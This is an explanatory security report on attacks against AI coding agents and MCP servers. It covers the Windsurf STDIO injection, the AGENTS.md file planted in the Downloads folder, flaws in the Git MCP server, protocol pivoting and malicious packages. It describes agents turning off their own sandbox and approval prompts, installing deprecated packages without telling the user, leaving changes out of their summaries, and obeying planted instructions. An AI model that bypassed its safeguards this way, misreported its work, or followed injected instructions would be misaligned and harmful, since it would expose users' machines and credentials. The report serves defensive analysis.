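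Several databases carry the same description, but they do not confirm it independently. Tenable's *CVE-2026-30615* cites OX's own advisory as its reference. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) shows that MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, assigned the number, and that the vendor and product fields contain "n/a". Software that checks those fields for vulnerable products would not find Windsurf.

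The patch status is also unclear. GCVE's record lists one affected version, 1.9544.26, and no fixed version, so users of later versions cannot tell whether the flaw is still there. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-30615* adds that earlier versions may be affected, "pending vendor confirmation".

### The dispute over the STDIO design

OX considers the Windsurf vulnerability one symptom of a systemic flaw. Anthropic publishes software kits for building MCP clients and servers, and the kits for every supported programming language pass the configured command to the operating system without checking it or warning the developer. Other companies' products that use the kits inherit this behaviour. OX says that its more than 30 disclosures led to ten CVE entries rated high or critical, and that it ran commands on six companies' live services.

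It proposed two options to Anthropic. Developers could define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list, or the kit could refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer set a flag marking this as unsafe.

Anthropic told OX that this was expected behaviour and not a valid vulnerability, because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, whose software connects agents to MCP servers, also called the behaviour expected. ITPro reports that Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters, but still holds developers responsible for securing their own code.

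Anthropic is right that a client cannot start local servers without running commands. Most programming languages also have a function for running commands, and developers don't call that function a vulnerability when a careless website passes a visitor's text to it. But Anthropic's reply depends on the user seeing the file change and being able to refuse it, which the table shows was not the case for all the products OX attacked. The last two columns assess the two proposed safeguards.

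| Product | How the attacker's command arrives | Would a list of complete, fixed commands stop it? | Would an approval prompt stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Injected text gets the agent to edit the configuration | Yes, if the agent cannot edit the list | Yes, if the user sees the command and refuses it |
| Letta, a hosted service for building agents | A signed-in customer alters a web request | Yes | No, because the attacker would be the one approving |
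| LangFlow, which people run on their own servers | Anyone who can reach an exposed server sends it a configuration | Yes | No, for the same reason |

Letta's interface offered customers only web connections to MCP servers, but Letta's servers also accepted STDIO configurations. LangFlow gave a session token to visitors who had not logged in. OX reported this on 11 January 2026, and LangFlow's maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March. In both products, the command ran on the operator's machine at an outsider's request, and the operator had no file change to approve.

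OX's research also exposes a weakness in its first proposal. Flowise, another tool for building agents, already had a list of permitted programs and removed special characters from what users entered. In effect it applied this rule:

allow ⇔ program ∈ P and the filtered arguments look safe

OX got past it in one step, because a program on the list could be told to run a different command. The same problem made it dangerous to put Python on Cursor's allow list. A stronger rule fixes the whole entry:

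allow ⇔ (program, arguments) ∈ L

An attacker then cannot choose any arguments, provided every entry in L is safe. This rule works for a hosted service, but it would frustrate the users of a code editor, who want to connect tools that the editor's maker doesn't know about. The editor could instead build L from the exact commands the user has approved, and store the list where the agent cannot change it.

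The unsafe flag would have helped less. It might have made GPT Researcher's developers consider who could supply a command, but Windsurf's developers knew that their editor started local programs. They would presumably have set the flag, and the attack would have worked as before. Still, adding a warning to a widely used kit would take little effort. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that Anthropic's refusal suggests a fix isn't easy without breaking functionality. That is a fair concern about a ban on arbitrary commands, but the flag would only require existing developers to add a line to their programs.

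Anthropic's own product has lacked the approval step that the company relies on. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that the security company Check Point found that a project's configuration file could make Claude Code start a malicious MCP server without warning the user. Anthropic has since fixed this, which is consistent with its view that the client should ask for approval, but the flaw shows how easily a client's developers can forget to include that step. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that such files now trigger Claude Code's prompt asking whether the user trusts the folder.

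In any case, asking users whether they trust a whole folder gives them weak protection. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, whose team also found flaws in the browsers built into five coding assistants, says that refusing makes the assistant unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft cited this prompt when they declined his reports, though Anthropic accepted a report filed a day later by another company, Noma Security. Weizman has an interest in finding such prompts inadequate, but a user who trusts a folder has not seen the command that a file in it will run, so trusting the folder can hardly count as approving the command.

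OX is more convincing on making the kits harder to misuse, and Anthropic on leaving the final check to the product's maker. Only the maker knows whether a command came from the owner, a stranger or an agent that had just read a web page.

### What OX's large figures count

OX claims in its headline that the design exposes more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers to "complete takeover". A download is one copy of a software package fetched from a registry. A company whose build system fetches the package every night adds 365 downloads a year, so the download figure is not a count of users or computers. The server figure is an upper limit, and OX does not explain in its technical post how it reached that number.

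Neither figure shows how many systems an attacker could take over. The attacker would need a way to supply the command, and a developer who uses the kit to start one fixed server of their own has not provided one. OX's smaller numbers are more informative. Its researchers ran commands on six live services and found more than 915 LangFlow installations on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The LangFlow figure counts machines that anyone could reach, not machines that OX had broken into.

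### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, begins with an alert from a customer's computer. A coding agent was about to install function-color, a JavaScript package that researchers already knew was malicious. Forever's software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. The instruction to install it came from a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

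Developers use AGENTS.md files to tell coding agents how a project works, such as which tools to use and how to run the tests. Codex reads the file before starting on the user's request and treats it as instructions. Claude Code has an equivalent, CLAUDE.md. ETN describes a hacker who put instructions for penetration testing in a CLAUDE.md file after Claude initially refused to help him break into Mexican government systems. Claude adopted the instructions in every later session.

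A developer normally writes such a file or receives it with a project. Forever showed that a web page can also put one in the Downloads folder and set its name and contents. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried Forever's demonstration page. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking and showed a notification, while Brave asked for approval. This test independently confirms that a page can deliver the file, but not that the customer's file arrived that way.

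Forever then ran the customer's file in an isolated virtual machine. The attack took these steps:

1. The user opens Codex in the Downloads folder and gives it any task. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, but Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).
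2. Codex reads the file, 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidelines with the attacker's instructions near the end. The length and tone help, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.
3. Codex adds an MCP server for "project tools" to its settings for the whole computer. The entry's command installs the malicious package.
4. Codex's sandbox blocks network access, so Codex starts a second copy of itself with the sandbox and the approval prompts switched off, and the installation goes ahead.

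Accounts differ on what prompted the last step. David writes that the file contained an instruction to start the second copy in this way. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, quotes Forever as calling the setting "a flag the model wrote itself". Both can be true if the model wrote the command because it was following the file's instruction. An agent may not need such an instruction, however. In Forever's separate test of Cursor's built-in browser, the sandbox blocked a command, and the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

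Trusting the Downloads folder failed in the same way as approving a tool before a rug pull. The user trusted the folder as it was at the time, and Codex applied that trust to a file that arrived later.

Forever calls this a kind of attack the industry had not documented. As far as the published record shows, that is true of the route through the Downloads folder, but others had already used the instruction file. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, reported in July that Codex's unattended mode would carry out planted instructions before the user's request. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious code library that wrote an AGENTS.md file when it detected Codex. The file got the agent to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the change out of its summaries.

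OpenAI told NVIDIA that the attack added little to the existing risk of a compromised library. This was reasonable, since the library's author could already run code in the same environment. The same argument would be weak for Forever, because a web page that saves a text file can't run anything at first.

### What the 90% measures

Forever says Codex "ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts". Most of those attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. Neither Help Net Security nor Cornelißen gives the number of attempts, and Cornelißen notes that nobody has checked the figures independently. The rate isn't implausible, though. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports that such instructions got agents to send out private data in up to 85% of cases.

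Each attempt started with the file in place and Codex open in the folder. For a user in general, the chance of an infection is a product:

P(infection) = P(file arrives) × P(Codex starts there, given the file) × P(Codex obeys, given both)

Forever measured only the last factor. For the second, it reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. Those customers are companies, and according to its executive summary, half of the companies measured "had employees running these assistants". A company with thousands of staff would count if just one employee did this, so the share of developers who do it could be far lower. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions from that folder, which suggests more than a few isolated accidents. Forever has described one case but has not published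 an estimate of how often attackers plant such files.

The damage the package would have done is also uncertain. David notes that the campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows computers, whereas the planted file relied on a macOS program to start the installation. Whoever wrote the file may have copied a known malicious package without checking that it suited the target. The method would work equally well with a package made for the Mac.

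Forever also wrote its own CLAUDE.md file to attack Claude Code, which it found much harder to fool. The file presented a settings change as the company's internal gateway, but the change sent Claude Code's requests to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers could use to take over the account. Claude made the change in about half the tests. The Codex test used a different file and asked for something different, so the two results can't be compared to show how much less vulnerable Claude Code is.

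With the changed address in place, the attacker's server can answer instead of the model the next time Claude Code starts in that folder. It can send back tool calls, including commands to run outside the sandbox, so the attacker no longer has to persuade a model to make them. In about a fifth of the tests, Forever ran code within the first session by getting Claude Code to start a helper agent that used the new address immediately.

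### Why the configuration outlasts the injection

An injected instruction normally loses its effect when the session ends and the software discards the context, but an MCP entry stays in the configuration file. Codex's settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session runs the attacker's command, whichever project the user opens. Switching to a model that always recognises injections would not help, because the client starts its servers without any input from the model. Deleting the planted AGENTS.md would not help either, because the command is now in the configuration file.

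Someone who finds such a file therefore has to check the agent's settings for servers and web addresses they did not add, remove any they find, and replace the agent's login tokens. Forever advises treating any computer where function-color was installed as compromised.

Attackers already use configuration files this way against ordinary code editors. Google Cloud describes a malicious VS Code project file that the editor processes when a developer opens the folder, which leads to outside code being downloaded and run. Google's analysts associated the file with a threat actor they were tracking.

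Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. VPNLab.io reports that neither company commented on the research and that both advise users to start agents in a project's own directory. Forever concedes too much, because Codex could read the project instructions it needs without letting them change the settings for every other project or start a copy of Codex without a sandbox. OpenAI could require the user to approve the exact command before a new MCP server runs. It could also ask again when an instruction file appears in a folder that the user trusted earlier, or never treat Downloads as trusted. Requiring approval of the command would also stop the Windsurf attack if the user read it.

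Until the companies make such changes, users have to avoid running the agent in the Downloads folder. Opening it in a subfolder is not enough. Since September, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md files where it finds no CLAUDE.md, and according to Cornelißen it also searches the folders above the one it starts in. A quick job on a downloaded file is safer in a new, empty folder outside Downloads.

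## Software flaws in MCP servers: Anthropic's Git server

The Windsurf and Codex attacks each added a server the attacker chose. Injected text can also get an agent to misuse a server that the user installed on purpose, if the server has an ordinary programming flaw. The security company Cyata found three such flaws in mcp-server-git, which lets agents use the version-control program Git. Anthropic maintains this server as a reference implementation, an example for other developers building servers.

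### How injected text reaches a local bug

A local MCP server on the STDIO transport needs to check the arguments it receives from a model, because the model's context may contain a stranger's text that leads it to write harmful ones. The server's developer might see little need for these checks, since the server takes requests only from the client that started it and the computer's owner might seem to be the only possible source of a harmful argument.

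Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* lists a README file, an issue and a web page as possible starting points for an attack. Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise an unfamiliar project whose README contains an instruction to use a Git tool on a folder elsewhere on the computer. If the model follows the instruction, the client forwards the call and the server carries it out. The attacker never connects to the developer's machine, so a firewall has no incoming connection to block.

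The attack works only if the model writes the harmful call and the server accepts it. The server's developer can do little about the model but can make the server refuse forbidden paths.

### Three missing checks

Git records the history of a folder of files, known as a repository. A user who sets up mcp-server-git can name the one repository the agent should work on. Cyata found that the server did not enforce this limit and that some of its tools accepted other dangerous arguments.

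| Flaw | What the server did not check | What a harmful call could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145 | Whether the path in a call matched the repository the user had named | Work on any repository on the computer | Version 2025.12.18 added the missing check |
| CVE-2025-68143 | Where the git_init tool created a new repository | Turn any folder the server could access into a repository | Anthropic removed the tool in version 2025.9.25 |
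| CVE-2025-68144 | Whether the text passed to git_diff and git_checkout named a version of the files or was an option for Git | Overwrite a file | Version 2025.12.18 rejects text that looks like an option and confirms that the text names a real version |

The default installation was vulnerable because the flaws were in the server's standard tools. Careful configuration did not help either. Each call carried its own path, and the server used that path without comparing it to the one in the configuration. To enforce the limit, a server needs a test like this:

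accept the call ⇔ resolve(p) is inside resolve(R)

Here p is the path in the call, R is the repository the user named, and "resolve" converts a path to its full location on the disk. Without that conversion, a path could start inside R and then lead out of it.

Cyata combined the first two flaws to read private files. An agent could turn the folder that holds a user's login keys into a repository, then use the server's other tools to load the contents into the model's context. The Git server could not send them to the attacker, who would have needed another tool or channel to get them out. The third flaw let an agent destroy data. Git has an option that writes a comparison to a file, so a call could overwrite a file with a comparison, which was usually empty.

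### From writing files to running code

To run code, Cyata needed a tool that could write files. Anthropic's filesystem server offers one, and code editors such as Cursor have their own. Git can run commands named in a repository's settings when it handles files, so anyone who can write those settings can choose which command Git runs.

The researchers first considered hooks, scripts that Git runs at moments such as a commit. Hooks didn't work because a hook file needs permission to execute, which neither the filesystem server nor the editors' tools set. The researchers then found another Git feature that passes a command straight to the system's command interpreter and doesn't need that permission. In the complete attack, the agent creates a repository in a folder it can write to, uses the filesystem server to add the settings and a script, and asks the Git server to stage a file (mark it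 for the next commit), which makes Git run the script.

The filesystem server works as intended in this attack, since it only writes text files where the user has allowed it to. But one of those files controls what Git runs, much as the MCP configuration file controlled what Windsurf started.

Cyata says its findings work "on any configuration out of the box". That is true of reading and overwriting files, but running code also required a way to write files. Cyata says most setups had one at the time, though some of these routes are now more restricted. The published severity scores cover each flaw separately, not the combined attack. The Hacker News (2026) lists the overwriting flaw at 8.1 on CVSS version 3 and 6.4 on version 4.

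Cyata, which sells software for controlling AI agents, does not report how often a model would follow an injection and make these calls. But the flaws are well established, because Anthropic accepted the report and fixed them.

### Six months to a fix

Cyata first reported the unchecked paths on 24 June 2025. A day later the report was marked "informative", meaning it did not call for a fix. The researchers kept looking for more serious consequences and sent a second report on 6 July, describing the overwriting flaw and how to run code. Anthropic reopened the case that month and accepted it in September. By contrast, Anthropic had told OX Security that starting arbitrary commands through STDIO was "expected behavior", according to ITPro.

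Anthropic removed git_init in September because the server is meant to work only on existing repositories, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), a Spanish vulnerability record. The December release added the other two checks. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the server now uses Git to check that the text in a call refers to a real version before using it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* gives 8 December as the cut-off for affected versions, but Cyata and The Hacker News give 2025.12.18 as the fixed version.

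That release did not add every missing check. According to GitLab's advisory database, the tool for staging files still accepted paths that led outside the repository. An agent could therefore stage a private file, and later commit and push operations could publish it. Version 2026.1.14 fixed this by staging files with Git's own command, which rejects such paths. Relying on Git's check is safer than writing a new one for each tool, because a developer can forget to write one.

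Cyata advises users to review which servers they run together, and this is still good advice after the update. Git still runs commands from a repository's settings, so an agent that works with Git should not be able to edit those settings without the user's approval.

### mcp-remote: a server that attacks the client

A model that resisted every prompt injection would have protected users of the Git server, but it would not have helped against CVE-2025-6514. That flaw, in the program mcp-remote, let a hostile server run commands on the user's computer without prompt injection.

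Many AI applications could at first connect only to local MCP servers. mcp-remote runs on the user's machine as a local server and passes messages to a remote one. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes how the attack works while the two are still arranging a login:

1. The user adds the remote server's address to the application's configuration, and the application starts mcp-remote.
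2. The server replies that the user must log in, and mcp-remote asks for the address of the login page.
3. The server sends back a specially written address.
4. mcp-remote tries to open the address in a browser. On Windows it does this through PowerShell, a program that runs commands, and PowerShell runs part of the address as a command.

On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had limited control over what they did. It thought further research might remove that limit.

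mcp-remote wrongly trusted the login address. The user's agreement to connect to a server should have let the server offer tools and ask for a login, but not run programs. The server could be malicious by design, or an attacker could have taken over an honest one. If the user had connected without encryption, an attacker on the same local network could also alter the messages.

JFrog rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer, Glen Maddern, fixed it promptly in 0.1.16. Users had good reason to trust the program, since Cloudflare's official documentation and a Hugging Face blog post both featured it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation, according to GCVE (2025), but it made that entry 24 minutes after the flaw was published, so the entry does not cover later attacks.

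### Archived servers that agents still install

Users of the Git server and mcp-remote could install an update, but some other servers will never get one. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports on research by Glow Labs, which studied transcripts of real coding sessions. In one session, a developer asked for a GitHub MCP server, and the agent chose an old reference server from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains. The old server's repository is archived and carries a notice that no security updates will be provided.

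In 98% of the sessions studied, the agent appears to have supplied the outdated package name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the package by name. Glow included only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an outdated server, so these figures do not measure how often agents make this mistake. The pattern appeared in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, among other products, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

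Glow also found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An injection can get the agent to start another program instead of the browser and so run any command. The agent's software treats the call as covered by the user's approval of web browsing. The maintainers closed Glow's report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025. Glow has seen no attacks that use the flaw.

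The outdated packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, since July 2025. Like OX's figure, this counts downloads rather than users, and agents did not make all of the downloads. Still, it shows that the code remained in use after it was archived.

The maintainers said they would consider marking the Puppeteer package as deprecated, which would display a warning at installation. An agent may ignore that warning. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, described a session in which the agent looked up a package, received a deprecation warning, installed the package anyway and did not tell the user. Owners also cannot remove popular packages, because npm allows removal only if a package had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The old GitHub server had 185,239.

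Cohen thinks model developers are unlikely to retrain their models to stop using the old names. Agent makers could block deprecated servers, but every maker would have to do so. He notes that security companies can already block such installations through the hooks that many agents provide, which is the kind of product a company like Glow could sell. The package owners could help most by fixing the flaws, because this would also protect people who keep using the old servers. If they will not maintain the code, they could publish a final version that does not start and shows the name of the replacement. That would break some working setups, but it would not depend on an agent passing on a warning.

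Employers can search their MCP configurations for the outdated packages and switch to the service provider's own server where one exists. Ordinary inventory tools may miss these packages because the agent downloads and runs the server without listing it among a project's dependencies, and because the flaws have no CVE numbers for a scanner to match.

### Instructions passed from agent to agent

An agent that never reads outside text can also trigger a flaw in a server if another agent gives it work. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated attacks of this kind on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, the US federal government and others.

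The first agent reads a malicious instruction in some content and passes it to a second agent as an ordinary task. The second agent might have refused the same request from an outsider, but it trusts requests from internal agents and carries it out. If the second agent has access to an MCP server with stored credentials or a connection to the internal network, the attacker gains that access through it. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting", because the instruction enters through one protocol and takes effect through another.

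The most serious flaw he reported was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases (CVE-2026-14540). NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* explains that the toolbox cleaned up the values it received but did not control redirects, the replies by which one web address sends a visitor to another. An attacker could supply a path that made a permitted service reply with a redirect to an internal address. The toolbox followed it and made the request from inside the network, where a firewall would not stop it. A safe client has to check every address along the way:

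follow a₀ → a₁ → … → aₙ only if IP(aᵢ) ∈ A for every i

Here a₀ is the first address, the others are the redirects, and A is the set of permitted network addresses. Google fixed this in version 1.5.0, which uses lists of permitted address ranges and blocks unsafe ones.

Google scored the flaw 8 out of 10 on version 4 of the CVSS scale, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026). Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-14540* lists a score of 6.1 on version 3 and an estimated chance of about 0.1% that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A second flaw, in a Rapid7 server for exporting data, let an attacker alter a database query. The Russian security site SecurityLab (2026) lists that flaw's score as 2.7.

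Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially prompt injection, and he is right about how the attack begins. The Google flaw is also weak evidence for a new class of attack. According to NVD, an attacker could supply the harmful path directly or through a prompt, so no chain of agents was necessary.

The handover still matters when a company decides where to put its checks, because a filter on incoming email or web pages will not examine messages between internal agents. The second agent's logs will also show a trusted agent as the source of the request. SecurityLab recommends treating messages from other agents as untrusted input and requiring separate authorisation for sensitive actions. That authorisation helps only if it depends on what the original user was allowed to do, because the first agent's own permissions may be much broader.

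## Malicious MCP servers and tampered packages

The developers of the Git server and mcp-remote made honest mistakes that attackers could exploit, but an attacker can also publish a malicious server. In September 2025, a developer released the package postmark-mcp on the npm registry. At first it only let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery service, but a later version also secretly sent the developer copies of users' outgoing mail. The security company Koi, which discovered the change, describes the package as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

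### An email server that copied its users' mail

Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm, so the name was free. According to Koi, the developer copied the server's code from GitHub and released it on npm under the same name. Fifteen versions worked normally before version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of outgoing messages. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also dates the change to that version.

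The developer released the fifteen versions too quickly for them to amount to a long record. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September. Koi warns about tools that work as expected for months before turning malicious, but this one took about two days. When Koi contacted the developer, they did not reply and deleted the package, which was gone from npm by 25 September. Copies already installed continued to forward mail.

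Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643. The two figures fit together because the package was on npm for only about ten days, but "a week" makes a single burst of downloads sound like a steady rate. Koi estimated the harm from its weekly figure:

1,500 downloads × 20% in active use = 300 organisations

300 organisations × 10 to 50 emails a day = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

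Koi calls its estimate of 300 organisations a guess, and only the number of downloads was measured. Koi counts each active download as a separate organisation, although one company can download a package many times. It also assumes that the server copied every email. But the code of version 1.0.18, as published by Snyk, adds the hidden copy in the tool for ordinary emails and not in the tool that fills in a template. Neither Koi nor Snyk names a victim, and the true number could be far below 300.

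### Why the agent behaved correctly

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a supplier. The model writes a tool call with the supplier's address, a subject and the text, and the client passes it to the server. The server adds the hidden recipient and sends the message through Postmark. It then returns a confirmation with the supplier's address and the subject, so the model correctly tells the user that the supplier has received the email.

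The attacker's address did not appear in the tool's description, arguments or reply, so it never entered the model's context. Unlike a poisoned description, which works by giving the model instructions, this attack gave the model no malicious instruction to refuse. A confirmation prompt would have shown the intended recipient, and a check for changed tool descriptions would have found no change.

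The copies left traces outside the agent, and Koi and Snyk both advise users to search their email logs for messages to the developer's domain. Someone who compared the code of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 could also have found the new line. Koi says that software it sells flagged the package because the package's behaviour had changed.

People wouldn't notice the same hidden line in an ordinary mail program either, which weakens Koi's argument that AI assistants make such an attack worse because they use a tool hundreds of times without checking whether something is wrong. Koi argues more persuasively that employees often install these servers without telling the security team, which then cannot check its logs for a program it doesn't know about.

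### How a malicious server reaches users

Most users find MCP servers in public registries, also called marketplaces. In *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) studied registries including Smithery, Pulse MCP and npm, and found that they did not vet submissions. They also found that attackers can take over the names of abandoned GitHub accounts. If a registry still points to one of these accounts, the attacker can supply the code that new users install.

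In April 2026, OX Security reported submitting a harmless server, built to stand in for a malicious one, to 11 MCP marketplaces. Nine accepted it, according to the company's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk Insights for Security Leaders*, also from OX Security, adds that the nine accepted it without any review and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, which leaves the result at one marketplace unexplained.

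This test measured whether a stranger could get a server listed, but it didn't measure how many people would install it. The result is still useful because Li and Gao had independently found the same lack of vetting. OX advises people to install servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry. That would have protected a user looking for Postmark's server, provided the registry listed the genuine one.

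Vetting an MCP server once is not enough if someone else hosts it. In *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article OX contributed to The Hacker News, OX researcher Moshe Siman Tov Bustan points out that a remote server can run code that differs from its public repository. OX analysed 15,465 listed servers, which shared 5,095 host names. About 2.3% of these names no longer led anywhere, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Anyone who registered one of those domains would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server.

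Coding agents can also bring in malicious packages. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an intrusion at a software company that the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over an active session of a coding assistant that the developers already trusted, and the assistant then recommended a poisoned Python package. Once installed, the package stole GitHub credentials and source code. The attacker then released a worm that spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories.

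### What OX's November study counted

In November 2026 OX published *Plug and Pray*, a study of 542,207 open-source components. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the study covered npm, the Python registry PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

Among the MCP servers OX flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that ran as soon as someone installed or imported the component. Among flagged skills, 26% contained injection or poisoning, and none contained such code. OX also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the flagged skills. Because this share is larger than 26%, OX presumably counts these instructions separately from prompt injection.

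These percentages describe the flagged components, not all 542,207. To find the share of all MCP servers that carry injection or poisoning, one would need to know how many OX flagged:

share of all servers = 22% × (flagged servers ÷ all servers)

If OX had flagged one server in a hundred, the answer would be 0.22%. Infosecurity Magazine does not give the number flagged, so the study is evidence of the methods attackers use, but not of how likely a user is to install a malicious server.

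Other studies report shares of everything they examined, and their results differ widely, largely because they counted different things. Trent cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious. SecurityBrief reports that the security company Island scanned 33,563 builds of MCP servers and found some security concern in 49%. Island does not treat those findings as confirmed vulnerabilities, and a legitimate server that can delete files might well raise a concern.

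OX found that 82% of the malicious MCP servers were already malicious in the first version it saw. A tool that looks for suspicious changes between versions would have found none in these servers, because there was no clean version to compare against. The true share could be somewhat lower, because "first seen" may not mean first published. If a researcher had first looked at postmark-mcp on its third day, the package would have counted as malicious from the start.

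### A tampered Claude Code extension

A user can also get malicious code from a listing with the right name and publisher. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served a tampered copy of Anthropic's official Claude Code extension. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that the copy was available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor says the incident affected at most 5,000 users.

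The attacker had added code at the start of the extension's main file. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* explains that the code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before the user did anything with Claude Code. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the computer remotely through SSH, then opened a connection to the attacker's server that let the attacker reach the computer. It also installed itself separately, so removing the extension did not remove it.

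This was ordinary malware that would have worked just as well in an extension for colouring text, because it did not need to deceive a model or make a tool call. The attacker may have chosen Claude Code because it was popular, or because developers who use coding agents tend to keep valuable credentials on their machines. The malware sent back the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access keys. An attacker could use that list to decide which computers to return to.

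According to Cursor, the remote access failed on most machines because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights. Phorion, a security company that analysed the extension, also found a programming error that often made the malware skip this step on Macs. The malware still collected information and added its key, so a user who turned on remote login later could have given the attacker access.

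More parties have confirmed this case than most others. Cursor acknowledged it within a day, and Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft published an analysis of the code. Anthropic told Microsoft that nobody had breached its systems. Accounts differ on how far the extension spread. Phorion says it found the malicious version on Open VSX, a marketplace that several editors use, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that Open VSX was affected.

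Help Net Security does not explain how the attacker got into the official listing. Cursor shut down the marketplace, changed its access keys and rebuilt it, as a company would if it thought an attacker might have had those keys. Attackers can get such access through prompt injection, as in the Cline case, but no one has reported that here.

Sharma points out that checking the publisher's name does not help when the publisher is real. He recommends watching what software does, since a coding extension has no good reason to add login keys. Such monitoring could also have caught the function-color package that the Codex instruction file tried to install. It would have been less useful against postmark-mcp, because an email server is supposed to send email.

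### What a pinned version fixes

Postmark-mcp and the tampered extension both became malicious in an update. Users who had pinned an earlier version, by naming the exact version to run instead of accepting the newest, would have been safe. Many MCP configurations specify the latest version. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports the security company Noma's finding that servers configured this way fetch new code every time the agent loads them. Skills are usually files that the user updates by hand, so they are harder for an attacker to change after installation.

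Pinning does not help when a server's first version is already malicious, as OX found for most of the servers it identified. For the others, the protection depends on what the user pins.

| What the configuration names | What can still change without the user's knowledge |
|---|---|
| The latest version of a package | The server's own code and all the packages it depends on |
| An exact version number | The packages it depends on |
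| A Git commit, which identifies one state of the code | The packages it depends on, and the server's own code if the agent does not check what it downloaded |
| A Git commit, with a lock file listing the exact contents of every package | Nothing, so known flaws remain too |
| The web address of a remote server | Everything behind the address |

The last row applies to 67% of the MCP servers in OX's November study. These servers ran on infrastructure that their publishers controlled, so outsiders could not verify the code.

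### Fifteen sets of dependencies under one version

James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that an MCP server in his company's lab had changed even though its configuration named a fixed release. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other packages it needs) over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including a cryptography package and the MCP software kit.

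The server's developers had supplied a lock file, but uvx, the program that started the server, ignored it. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it downloaded versions of the dependencies from PyPI that met the package's general requirements. An attacker who took over any of those dependencies could therefore have got code onto the machine without touching the server or its configuration.

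Lagermann does not report finding malicious code among the changed packages. The danger comes from how often the environment was rebuilt. One server started 162 times in a week, mostly from a stored copy, but uvx still built a new copy about every two days. If a hijacked package stays online for h hours and rebuilds happen every T hours, the chance that a rebuild falls within that period is roughly

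h ÷ T, when h is smaller than T

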